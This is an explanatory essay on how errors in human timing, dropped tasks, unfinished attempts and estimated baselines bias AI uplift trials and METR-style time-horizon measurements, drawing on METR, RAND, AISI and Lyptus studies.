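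Adding the same number of minutes to every reported time, or subtracting it, changes the percentage of time saved but not the number of minutes saved. Suppose a task takes 40 minutes with AI and 60 without, a saving of 33%. If everyone also counts ten minutes spent reading the study's instructions, the times become 50 and 70, and the saving shrinks to 29%. If everyone forgets ten minutes of work, the times become 30 and 50, and the saving grows to 40%. The difference is 20 minutes in all three cases. Errors that multiply every time by the same factor change the difference in minutes but not the percentage. People probably make both kinds of error.

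Rounding can cause bias even when people round the same way in both arms. If they round up to the next half hour, a task that takes 40 minutes with AI and 60 without is reported as 60 in both arms, and the saving disappears. Over many tasks of different lengths, rounding up adds about 15 minutes per task on average, so it works much like adding a constant to every time and makes the effect of AI look smaller.

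### Replacing, dropping and trimming times

Chat logs and agent transcripts have timestamps, so a team may have recorded times for people who used AI and only self-reports for everyone else. Replacing self-reports with recorded times in only the AI arm can bias the measured uplift, even though the recorded times are more accurate. Suppose tasks really take 60 minutes in both arms and everyone reports 48. The reports alone would correctly show no effect. If the team uses recorded times for the AI arm, it will compare 60 minutes with 48 and find a 25% slowdown.

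A milder form of this error, which is easy to miss, can occur when the team uses recordings where they exist and reports for the remaining tasks. If 80% of the tasks with AI and 40% of those without have recordings, the averages will be 57.6 minutes with AI and 52.8 without, a false slowdown of 9%. It would be safer to use reports for every task in the main analysis, then compare reports and recordings separately on the tasks that have both.

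Some teams drop tasks where the reported time doesn't match the recording. This removes the worst reporting errors, but it can change the mix of tasks. For example, a study might have ten tasks in each arm, five that take 40 minutes and five that take 120, and AI might have no effect on these times. On three of the long tasks with AI, the person left the recording running during a break while the agent worked, so the team drops them. The average with AI falls from 80 minutes to 63, a false saving of 21%. Adjusting for how long each task was expected to take would help, but only to the extent that the long tasks had longer forecasts.

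The published counts for METR's first trial imply that the filters on its labelled recordings, including the one for discrepancies of more than 20%, removed 30 of the 74 recordings where AI was allowed (41%) and 24 of the 54 where it was not (44%). These similar shares are reassuring, but the filters could have removed different kinds of tasks from each arm. A team that uses a filter should report these counts and give the result with and without the filter.

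Removing waiting time shortens only the times recorded with AI, because people wait for the model only when they use it. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes without AI and 66 with it, including 12 minutes of waiting for the model. The full times show a 10% slowdown, but removing the wait cuts the time with AI to 54 minutes, a 10% saving. The full time is relevant if the person can do nothing useful while waiting, and the trimmed time is relevant if they can spend those minutes on other work.

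Participants need to know which time to report. Becker and colleagues' instructions on active time didn't mention waiting for AI, so developers had to decide whether it counted. Waiting took up only about 4% of their time, so their choice could hardly have changed the result, but it would matter a great deal with an agent that runs for an hour.

Removing idle time can bias a comparison in either direction. Developers in the first trial were idle for a somewhat larger share of their time when AI was allowed, and one said he spent time on Twitter while waiting for it. If AI causes the distraction, removing the idle minutes leaves out time lost to using AI and makes it look more helpful than it is. But a screen also shows no activity when someone is thinking. If people think more between edits when they work alone, removing these pauses excludes real work from the times without AI and makes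 AI look less helpful than it is.

### Filling in missing times and correcting the rest

In the first trial, 27 of the 246 tasks had no time for changes after review, because nobody had reviewed them by the end of the study. Becker and colleagues imputed (estimated) each missing time using the average for the task's arm. This assumes that the missing times resembled the known ones in the same arm. Using one average for both arms would have assumed that AI made no difference to these times, which would usually pull the result towards zero.

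The team then tested extreme alternatives. It assumed that every missing time was an hour in one arm and zero in the other, then reversed the two. The estimated slowdown, originally 19%, became 14% in one case and 23% in the other. (The paper attributes the 14% to the case that adds an hour to the AI tasks, but lengthening those tasks can't make a slowdown smaller, so it has presumably swapped the two figures.)

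The result changed so little because the missing times were short. An hour on each of 27 tasks averages less than seven minutes per task across the whole trial, and tasks took about two hours on average. The test is therefore good evidence that the missing review times did not create the slowdown. The same test would be much less reassuring if a study had no time at all for one task in nine, because nobody could assume that an unfinished task took at most an hour longer than it seemed.

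A team can also record a random subsample of tasks, estimate *b* separately for each arm, and divide each arm's reported times by its own estimate. Using a single *b* for both arms would change every time by the same proportion, so the ratio between the arms, including any bias, would stay the same.

Separate estimates can correct the bias but add uncertainty. Suppose the team records 30 tasks in each arm, and individual reports are typically off by about 30% in either direction. The estimate of *b*(AI) / *b*(no AI) would then have a margin of error of about 15%, as large as the bias in the example where people reported 51 minutes instead of 60. In METR's first trial, a correction this imprecise would widen the confidence interval from between +2% and +39% to between about −4% and +48%, even if the estimate stayed at 19%.

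The correction also depends on the recordings measuring the same thing as the reports. If recordings include lunch breaks and reports don't, the estimate of *b* will be too low, and the bias will cancel only if breaks take up the same share of time in both arms. People who know that a task is being recorded may report its time more carefully, in which case *b* from the recorded tasks won't apply to the others.

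### Working on two tasks at once

Timing becomes harder when an agent does one task while the person does another. Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes assigning task A to an agent. The agent then works for 40 minutes while the developer completes task B by hand, and the developer spends another 10 minutes reviewing the agent's result. Without AI, A would have taken 50 minutes and B 40, for a total of 90.

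| Way of timing | Task A | Task B | Total | Compared with 90 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From start to finish | 60 | 40 | 100 | 11% more |
| Hands-on time only | 20 | 40 | 60 | 33% less |

Only an hour has passed, so start-to-finish times count the 40 minutes twice. On task A alone, AI slowed the developer by 20% if measured by start-to-finish time, but saved 60% if measured by hands-on time. Hands-on time gives the correct total here, but only because the developer can divide the hour neatly between the two tasks. A developer who keeps switching between them has to guess which task each minute belongs to.

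Randomly assigning each task to be done with or without AI can also bias the results when a developer works on one task while an agent works on another. Suppose the agent is working on task A, and the developer is doing task B without AI but keeps stopping to check on the agent. B might then take 45 minutes instead of 40. Using AI on A caused the extra five minutes, but the trial would add them to the time for working without AI. One remedy is to assign whole days or people to a condition and compare how much work they finish in the same number of hours.

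### People who never finish

Some participants don't finish difficult tasks, so a study has no completion times for them. Suppose ten people in each arm have 240 minutes to complete a task. Without AI, two finish, after 60 and 100 minutes. With AI, four finish, after 40, 60, 110 and 150 minutes.

| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who finish | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 | twice as many |
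| Average time of those who finish | 80 minutes | 90 minutes | 13% more |
| Average for everyone, up to 240 minutes | 208 minutes | 180 minutes | 13% less |
| Average for everyone, up to 120 minutes | 112 minutes | 105 minutes | 6% less |

Comparing only the people who finish can make AI seem to slow the work down, because the finishers in the two groups are not alike. AI may have helped the two strongest people finish in 40 and 60 minutes instead of 60 and 100, and helped two weaker people finish who would otherwise have failed. The weaker people are slower, so they raise the AI group's average. Random assignment made the full groups comparable, but comparing only finishers undoes this.

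The average for everyone avoids selection bias by counting each unfinished attempt as the full time limit. Someone who gives up after 50 minutes should count as 240 minutes, because otherwise giving up would look like working fast. Statisticians call this average the restricted mean survival time. It measures how long people go without succeeding within the limit, so it combines the success rate with speed. It depends on the limit, as the last two rows show, and it doesn't measure how long the unfinished attempts would have taken.

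Hong and colleagues used this measure in their biology trial. In the cell-culture task, people with language models succeeded about six days earlier on average than those with only the internet (P = 0.02). Some of that gain comes from more people succeeding, since the success rate was 13.5 percentage points higher with language models. If the extra successes came 15 days before the end on average, they would account for about two of the six days. Participants also chose which tasks to work on, so some may have succeeded earlier because they started earlier. The other tasks showed no significant difference in time, which makes the one positive result weaker evidence than if the trial had tested only that task.

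Excluding people who dropped out also affected the trial's results. Twenty-five participants stopped early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as not completing the workflow. Excluding them raises success in cell culture to 79.7% with language models and 62.5% without, and the difference becomes statistically significant (P = 0.025, compared with 0.059 for everyone). The exclusion probably caused little bias, because it removed 13 people from one arm and 12 from the other. Still, people may have left the two arms for different reasons, so the analysis of everyone is safer.

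### RAND's trial of computer attacks

Unfinished attempts make the times especially hard to interpret in a trial that the research institute RAND ran from September 2025 to January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, in which 157 people attempted three attack chains, each a series of steps for breaking into a computer system. The participants included both novices and people with technical backgrounds, and half of the participants had access to AI chatbots.

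Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, while technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Neither result was statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

The 2.2-fold speedup compares only people who finished, and AI may have changed which people finished. Participants in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) had eight hours. Suppose, for example, that 10% of novices finished without AI in an average of 4.4 hours, and 28% finished with AI in an average of 2 hours. Finishers would be 2.2 times faster with AI. But if everyone who didn't finish is counted as taking the full eight hours, the averages are 7.6 and 6.3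 hours, a ratio of only 1.2. This smaller ratio mostly reflects how many people still failed, so it isn't a better estimate of how much AI speeds up a novice who can do the task.

The 2.2 could be too high or too low. If the people who finished only because they had AI were slow, their times would hide some of the speed-up for people who could have finished alone. The time limit would also lower the apparent speed-up, because it removes the slowest attempts without AI and makes unaided work look faster than it is. But AI might have let some novices finish very quickly when they would otherwise have failed. Their short times would raise the apparent speed-up, although there are no unaided times to compare them with.

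Technical participants' completion rates differed less between the arms, so their figure of 1.4 may be easier to interpret. The novices' higher figure of 2.2 doesn't establish that AI speeds up novices more. Some of the difference could come from AI changing which novices finished, and with so few finishers, some could be chance.

Chatbot refusals also affected the times. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. Subtracting the time spent dealing with refusals would estimate how fast people might be with a model that never refused, but it would overstate the benefit of the chatbots they actually had.

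The times are already a poor guide to newer tools. In April 2026, Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a coding agent. It solved each one in under an hour with simple prompts and minimal oversight. A new trial with such agents might have few unfinished attempts, but the researchers would have to decide whether to count the agent's running time or only the time a person spent supervising it.

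### METR's later trial with developers

METR began a second trial in August 2025 and encountered several of these problems at once (METR, 2026). It collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first trial. As before, the developers listed their own tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. By then, many developers had started using agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

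For the returning developers, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, they took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, and METR thinks both estimates probably understate how much AI helped.

The main reason is that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those METR surveyed said they had held back some tasks for this reason. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made developers less willing to accept such tasks.

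If developers withhold a task before random assignment, it is missing from both arms, so the comparison between them is still fair. But the result applies only to tasks that developers were willing to do without AI. If AI helps more with the tasks they withhold, as developers expect, the trial will understate its average effect on their work. In the first trial, developers' forecasts gave some indication of which tasks AI would help with most.

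An outside analysis provides weak evidence that this was also true in the later trial. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% time saving for both groups of developers combined. The saving was 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD chose the one-hour cutoff after trying alternatives, partly because it gave a larger difference, and did not report the uncertainty, so the gap may be exaggerated or due to chance.

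TFD also tried to estimate how much the missing data could affect the result. It assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the ones in the data with the largest savings, which gave an overall saving of about 20%. TFD acknowledges that this is a rough exercise rather than a correction, and the true figure could be higher or lower. The calculation can't represent tasks unlike any that developers submitted. If one task in ten were like the one that takes 2 hours instead of 20, and AI saved 6% on the others, the average saving on the log scale would be about 25%.

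Unfinished tasks threaten the comparison more seriously, because developers abandon them after learning whether they can use AI. Some were less likely to finish a task when METR had forbidden AI, and one finished none of the tasks where it was forbidden. Suppose four tasks would take 30, 60, 90 and 180 minutes without AI, and AI would cut each by a third. With AI, they take 60 minutes on average. If a developer abandons the 180-minute task when AI is forbidden, the remaining three also average 60 minutes, so the measured saving is zero.

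In this example, adjusting for the forecast would recover the time saving, because the remaining tasks without AI could be compared with AI tasks of the same expected length. The adjustment wouldn't help if the abandoned task had looked easy beforehand and turned out to be hard. Dropped tasks therefore probably make AI look less useful than it is, unless developers tend to drop quick but tedious tasks. In that case, the remaining tasks without AI would be unusually long, and AI would look more useful than it is.

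Overlapping work can bias measured uplift in either direction. Reported times would understate the labour developers saved if they counted the whole time an agent ran while they worked on something else, and overstate it if they left out minutes spent checking on the agent. METR considered overlapping work and unfinished tasks less severe problems than the selection of developers and tasks, but it called the times unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once.

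Some developers' work also differed in quality between conditions, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. The times would understate the value of AI if developers used it to produce more thorough work, and overstate it if they accepted worse code. The kinds of task may have changed too, since some developers said they now choose work that suits an agent. Time saved on such tasks isn't necessarily time saved on the work they would otherwise have done.

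The change from a 19% slowdown in the first trial to an 18% saving among returning developers is therefore hard to interpret. Better tools could explain much of it, but only 10 of the original 16 developers returned, and they were paid less and worked on different tasks. The likely biases mostly make the later saving look too small, so they aren't a good reason to dismiss it, but we can't use them to work out its true size.

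### Repairing the analysis or changing the trial

The uplift researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested several remedies, including measuring progress on parts of a task as well as on the whole. This gives researchers something to compare when few people finish. Hong and colleagues, for example, tracked 22 laboratory steps and found that 21 of them were completed by a larger share of the people with language models than of those without. In RAND's trial, AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain.

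Researchers can also avoid much of the bias from unfinished attempts by timing the early steps, which most people complete. However, they can't assume that a speed-up on those steps will continue, because only a selected group reaches the later ones. One expert also recommended using several measures of performance. For a timed task, these could include the success rate, the quality of the work and the average time up to the limit.

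When people or tasks have dropped out, researchers can reweight those that remain. If developers finish only half of the long tasks without AI, counting each finished one twice restores the original mix of long and short tasks. This works if the finished tasks resemble the abandoned ones of the same length, but not if developers abandoned the hardest ones. It also can't correct for the missing tasks of a developer who finished none without AI.

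The experts also recommended adjusting for people who don't follow their assignment. Suppose AI saves an average of 12 minutes per person in the group with access, but only 80% of them use it. If access makes no difference to the other 20%, and nobody in the group without access uses AI, the average saving among users is 12 / 0.8, or 15 minutes. Dropping the people who ignored the AI would be less reliable, because they may be faster or slower than everyone else for other reasons.

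Interaction logs can show who used AI, for how long, and when they revised its output. Several experts valued them for checking what participants had done. But the logs are usually much more detailed in the AI arm, so using them to correct times could bring back the false slowdown that comes from correcting only one arm. They are more useful for finding problems, such as an agent that ran for an hour while the person worked on something else, if the team then applies the same timing rule to both arms.

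One expert advised estimating the size of an effect instead of testing only whether AI helps. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls for effect sizes with confidence intervals and for sensitivity analyses, which repeat the calculation under different assumptions. METR's test of missing review times is a good example of a sensitivity analysis. The guidelines also recommend a threshold of P < 0.005 for new claims about AI's impact, which the six-day gain in cell culture would not meet.

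None of these analyses can recover tasks that developers never submitted, and Paskov and colleagues report that experts see them as a complement to good design, not a substitute. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that developers are more willing to follow their assignments. It could also give everyone fixed tasks so that developers can't withhold the ones they most want to do with AI, but this would be less realistic than letting them work on their own projects. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or nothing would reduce selective submission of tasks and make overlapping work easier to count. But even fewer developers might agree to take part if they risked losing AI entirely, and METR would need more of them to detect the same effect.

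## Where do the human times behind time horizons come from?

Human times matter even in studies where agents work alone, because a time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which an agent succeeds half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. They ran each agent about eight times on each of 170 tasks and fitted the curve

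chance of success = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)^β],

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is a logistic curve on the logarithm of time, so going from 5 to 10 minutes reduces the odds of success by the same factor as going from 5 to 10 hours.

The human times enter the formula only through the ratio *t*/*h*. If every time is 25% too long, the best-fitting *h* will also be 25% too long. Suppose three models released six months apart have true horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours. The study would report 1.25, 2.5 and 5 hours, which are all too high, but the reported horizon would still double every six months.

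The measured growth rate does change if the error depends on task length. Suppose the times are correct for one-hour tasks but twice too long for 16-hour tasks, with the error growing steadily in between. When the true horizon rises from 1 hour to 16, it doubles four times, but the measured horizon rises from 1 hour to 32 and doubles five times, so growth looks 25% faster. The same twofold error spread over a 10,000-fold range of task lengths would add one doubling to about 13, so growth would look only 7.5% faster. METR's tasks span roughly that range, which is why one of the paper's main authors, writing for METR in January 2026, argued that such errors would hardly affect the long-run doubling time of about seven months. Such errors could matter more for the trend over the past year or two.

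Kwa and colleagues found a likely case of this on SWE-bench Verified. Its task lengths are annotators' estimates of how long an engineer would need after spending a few hours getting to know the code. With these estimates, the time horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The estimates were too low compared with the times METR's contractors took, most of all on the easiest tasks. This would make the weaker models' horizons too short and the measured growth too fast.

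### How METR timed people

Most of METR's tasks longer than a minute come from HCAST, a collection of problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. For the human baselines, METR hired professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They worked in the same computer environment as the agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio so reviewers could check for cheating. The professionals earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other people who tried the task.

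Of approximately 460 attempts, Kwa and colleagues kept 286 successful ones. They excluded failures, attempts at tasks outside the study, and attempts with other problems, such as the use of forbidden AI tools. (The paper's main text counts 558 attempts, apparently because it adds those for RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems.)

METR got the times for its other tasks differently. On RE-Bench, people had eight hours to get the best score they could. METR therefore set every task's length at eight hours and counted an agent as successful if it matched the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. These people could use AI tools, which may have made the pass mark too high. For 66 tasks that take seconds, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password, METR timed its own staff with a web app, because the ordinary setup would have added seconds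 or tens of seconds to each time.

The team also closely reviewed recordings of 50 attempts. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This overhead can double the length of a ten-minute task but makes little difference to one that takes all day. It therefore makes growth in time horizons look slower, the opposite of the error on SWE-bench Verified.

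Human times can depend heavily on who does the task. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to solve a few real problems from one of METR's own code repositories as the staff who maintained it. The maintainers fixed one bug in 5 minutes, while a contractor needed 81. The agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. METR's page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, accordingly describes a two-hour task as two hours of work for someone with little or no background knowledge of the project, such as a new hire.

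### When nobody completed the task

METR had no successful baseline for 21 of the original HCAST tasks, so its researchers estimated how long those tasks take people. They based the estimates on the lengths of similar tasks and of quality-assurance runs, in which people tried a task without following all the rules for baselines.

The pseudonymous HCAST contributor abstractapplic objected to this in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (2025). They explain that nobody had completed their task under baseline conditions, so METR's main evidence was the number of hours reported by a playtester. abstractapplic had recruited the playtester, and both of them earned more if that number was higher. abstractapplic says they were honest and trusts that the playtester was too, but is uneasy about relying on figures that people have a financial reason to exaggerate. The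 resulting estimates also look odd, since METR's data gave 18 hours for the easy version of the task and 10 hours for the hard one.

This time is self-reported, and people were paid more for reporting a longer one, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. In a trial, similar exaggeration in both arms can cancel out when the arms are compared, but a single task's length has no second arm, so any exaggeration remains.

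Two of the paper's authors replied in the comments, though neither addressed the playtester's pay. Thomas Kwa wrote that METR had already spent over $150,000 on baselines and had made as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable. He wished that every task had a baseline but expected METR to move to a different way of assessing safety before that happened. Megan Kinniment wrote that METR was most confident that the trend was exponential, less confident about the exact doubling time, even less confident about the horizons themselves, and least confident that the results applied to real software work.

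The contributor's own reanalysis supports METR's trend. When abstractapplic removed all the tasks with estimated human times, the projected date at which agents could do month-long tasks hardly changed. One explanation is that METR's estimates were good. Another is that most of those tasks were so hard that agents always failed them, so their exact length made little difference.

The second explanation would no longer apply today. Suppose an agent's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, which is typical of the original paper. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour then has a 12% chance of solving a 10-hour task and a 7% chance of solving a 20-hour one, so failure is unsurprising whichever label is right. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the chances are 54% and 39%. That agent will solve many of these tasks, and each success counts as stronger evidence of ability if the task is labeled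 20 hours. abstractapplic warned in 2025 that the estimates might start to matter for the next year's agents.

### Which attempts count, and how to average them

Even with accurate recordings, evaluators have to decide how to turn several attempts into one task length. Suppose one person completes a task in 1 hour, another takes 4 hours, and a third gives up after 6.

| Rule | Task length |
|---|---|
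| Geometric mean of the successes (METR's rule) | 2.0 hours |
| Arithmetic mean of the successes | 2.5 hours |
| Geometric mean, counting the failure as 6 hours | 2.9 hours |
| Arithmetic mean, counting the failure as 6 hours | 3.7 hours |

The arithmetic mean adds the times and divides by how many there are, so times of 1 and 4 give (1 + 4) / 2 = 2.5. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the root, here √(1 × 4) = 2, so one very slow person has less influence. METR chose the geometric mean because human times are roughly log-normal, with a long tail of slow attempts, and because it predicts agents' success better. According to METR, arithmetic means would be about 25% higher.

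Switching to the arithmetic mean would lengthen only tasks whose times come from two or more successful baselines. Many of the longest tasks have estimated times instead, so the switch would probably raise the newest models' horizons by less than 25% and make recent growth look slightly slower.

Dropping failed attempts also shortens the measured task lengths, because the people who fail would often have needed the longest. The last two rows of the table are minimums, since the third person might have needed far more than 6 hours. In an extreme example from abstractapplic, if people were cut off at eight hours, a task that takes anywhere from 1 to 10 hours would appear about as long as one that takes 1 to 100, because only attempts that finish within eight hours count.

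Kwa and colleagues left out failures because some people lacked the right expertise or seemed to have become bored, and the payment scheme encouraged people to guess or give up early so that they could move to a task with better expected earnings. A failure after 6 hours therefore doesn't prove that the task takes longer than 6 hours. But some people surely failed because the task was hard, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out failures biases task lengths downwards. They expect the largest bias on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. The bias would make agents look less capable than they are.

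METR also tried another rule in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), a follow-up that covers several other benchmarks. It adjusted task lengths for the human success rate, where known, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of tasks that many people fail. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares agents with people's actual reliability at each task length, instead of requiring 50% success at every length. By that standard, it projects human-level horizons in roughly 2026 or 2027.

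Comparing agents with METR's human baseliners sets a low bar. Kwa and colleagues estimated the baseliners' own time horizon at only about 1.5 hours, although METR paid baseliners for up to 8 hours per task. If much of the shortfall came from people giving up because they had a financial incentive to do so, an agent that matched them would not necessarily match a motivated professional.

METR thinks that different conventions for human times could change horizons by a factor of more than 1.25. One such convention is how skilled the people timed should be, since top engineers would finish every task faster than METR's contractors. A 25% change is still small compared with the other uncertainty. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR's description of its current task suite, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. Adding 25% would raise the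 horizon to 400 minutes.

### The longest tasks have the weakest times

The current suite has 228 tasks. For most of them, METR still uses the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Where it lacks reliable baselines, it uses expert estimates or times from quality-assurance runs. When it updated the suite, it also revised the human times for 26 existing tasks. The suite now has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but five of these have human baselines, down from six.

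Those five tasks may also lack measured completion times. METR doesn't name them, but the suite contains exactly five RE-Bench tasks, whose length METR fixed at eight hours. If these are the same tasks, every length above eight hours in the suite is an estimate. That is plausible because people who were paid for at most eight hours could hardly produce a longer successful time.

*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), also from METR, measures how noisy the times are. It checked baselines using tasks that several people had completed, and checked estimates against later baselines of the same tasks. About 80% of single attempts were within a factor of 3 of the task's true length, and about 80% of estimates were within a factor of 4, so a task estimated at 16 hours could easily take 4. METR could check estimates only for tasks that someone had completed, and estimates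 for other tasks may be worse.

Random errors of this size inflate the horizons of the strongest models. The tasks with the longest labels will include a disproportionate number whose times METR overestimated, just as the top scorers on a test include a disproportionate number who were lucky, and the strongest models solve many of those tasks. To estimate the effect, METR added artificial noise to the times, measured how much the horizons grew, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR stresses that the method is very uncertain and can't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60% for frontier models. Capping every task at eight hours lowered recent horizons by only 10% to 15%.

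Dropping failed attempts probably makes long tasks look too short, while noise probably makes the longest time labels too long. These errors partly offset each other, but nobody has measured the net effect. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that most of the longer tasks lack baselines, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could lead METR to misjudge the acceleration of progress in 2025. METR now says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite.

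### Human times in cyber evaluations

AISI's cyber evaluations have a similar gap. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks in its suite of self-contained security problems and used expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human baselines for them. In AISI's tests, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. To determine that model's horizon, AISI would need longer tasks that the model sometimes fails, as well as better baselines.

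These problems affect AISI's estimates of growth less. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results. Comparing these doubling times would still be valid if AISI's experts were consistently 50% slower than METR's, but comparing the time horizons themselves would not.

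Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, has applied METR's method to offensive cybersecurity. Its founder, Sean Peters, began with a study in June 2025 that found a time horizon of only 6 minutes for the best models. Peters (2025) acknowledges in *Extending cyber task horizons* that the human times in that study relied heavily on AI assistance instead of professional baselines. They also drew on "first blood" times, the time the first team in a hacking competition took to solve a problem. In the discussion of *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, Peters agreed that these times reflect the fastest team, not a typical expert, and that they could be a significant reason the horizons were so short.

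Lyptus recruited professionals for the larger study that followed. Its recruitment notice, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, offered paid work on tasks matched to each person's skills, to supply "real-world time data". According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, the resulting dataset has 291 tasks with completion transcripts and time estimates that ten professionals calibrated. That wording suggests that some times were measured and others estimated, but Clark gives no breakdown. Many are probably estimates, because measuring a time for every task would have required the professionals to complete an average of 29 tasks each.

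Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 3.2 hours in the new study, 32 times the 6 minutes in Peters's first study. Lyptus's doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 would account for only about a 2.6-fold increase over the eight months or so between the two studies. Most of the rest must come from changes in method, including the human times, the choice of tasks and how the agents were run. The limit on how much text an agent may process, for example, has a large effect. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its budget increased from two million tokens to ten million. Yet the doubling time in the first study was roughly 5 months, close to the later 5.7, even though the horizons were much shorter.

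## Can uplift be estimated from transcripts alone?

Many people no longer want to work without AI, so some researchers have tried to estimate uplift from transcripts of AI-assisted work alone, without a comparison group. They use the transcripts to estimate roughly how long people spent, and a language model to estimate how long the same work would have taken without AI.

### METR's study of its own staff

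METR's Amy Deng tried this in *Analyzing coding agent transcripts to upper bound productivity gains from AI agents* (2026). The study used 5,305 transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff had produced with Claude Code in January 2026, leaving out any with confidential information. For each person and each day, it calculated

time savings factor = estimated time without AI / estimated time with AI.

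METR calculated the time with AI from timestamps. It divided the day into 10-minute windows and counted each one in which the person typed at least one message to an agent. It counted a window only once even if the person was using several sessions at the same time.

METR used two models to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. GPT-4o summarised what the agent had done in each transcript but left the code changes intact. GPT-5 then read the shortened transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer with full context would have needed to produce the successful output. METR told GPT-5 not to count time for failed requests, work the person had abandoned, or setting up and managing agents.

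Suppose a developer's transcripts for one day contain the following work.

| Work | Estimated time without AI |
|---|---|
| Repairing the invoice program | 2 hours |
| Adding a monthly report | 6 hours |
| Planning an export feature, then dropping it | 0 |
| Configuring a second agent | 0 |
| Total | 8 hours |

The developer typed messages during 9 ten-minute windows in one session and 7 in another, with 4 windows in common. That leaves 12 different windows, or two hours, so the time savings factor is 8 / 2 = 4. If METR had counted the sessions separately, the time with AI would have been 160 minutes and the factor only 3.

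The two hours include the time spent on the dropped feature and on configuring the agent. This is mostly fair, because failed requests and setup are part of using AI. But people also drop ideas when they work alone, and the estimate without AI leaves that time out, which makes the factor a little too low.

The windows are a rough measure of working time. The same 10 minutes may be counted for someone who sends one message and then spends half an hour reading the agent's code, and for someone who types a single word and then stops working. Some messages that look human may come from an agent that started another session, though METR checked 100 messages from its most advanced user and found no obvious cases.

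The estimated factors for the seven people ranged from 2.1 to 11.6, or from about 1.5 to 13 once METR allowed for variation between days. Six of the seven were below 6.4. The person with the highest factor ran an average of 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. A second agent can add hours to the estimated time without AI while adding nothing to the time with AI. This saving is real if both agents do useful work, but METR notes that the extra tasks may be less valuable.

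The highest figure, a factor of 11.6, is hard to take literally. That person was active on 26 days, for an average of 11.3 hours a day. The factor implies that each day's work would have taken roughly 130 hours unaided, and the month's work more than a year and a half of full-time work.

### Checking estimates against other estimates

METR compared GPT-5's estimates of how long the work in transcripts would have taken without AI with 34 human estimates. Four staff members estimated times for 26 of their own transcripts, and one staff member estimated times for eight more from the resulting code changes and issues. GPT-5's estimates were typically within a factor of 2 to 3 of the human ones, and usually higher. The correlation between the logarithms of the two sets of estimates was 0.83.

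If GPT-5 had tripled every human estimate, the correlation would still have been 1, but the time savings factor would have been three times too high. The correlation is also uncertain because it is based on only 34 pairs, and its 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.68 to 0.91.

A bigger problem is that the human figures are counterfactual estimates too. Nobody did any of these tasks without AI, and 26 of the 34 estimates came from people judging their own work. The developers in METR's 2025 trial badly misjudged how AI had affected their own work. The correlation is therefore good evidence that GPT-5 can predict what METR's staff would guess, but much weaker evidence that either set of estimates is accurate.

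GPT-5's estimates were not necessarily too high, because human estimates can be too low. A finance professional expected the tasks in *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of financial work, to take 12.5 hours on average, but analysts took more than 18. Some of that gap arose because the analysts had to follow detailed rubrics, so METR's staff may not have made the same error. If they did, GPT-5's higher estimates could be more accurate.

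METR also asked several staff members, at the end of a day or the start of the next, how many times faster Claude Code had made that day's work. Every answer was lower than the factor calculated from that person's transcripts. METR takes this as further evidence that GPT-5 overestimates how long the work would take without AI. If the staff were too optimistic, as the developers in the 2025 trial were, the true savings would be even smaller.

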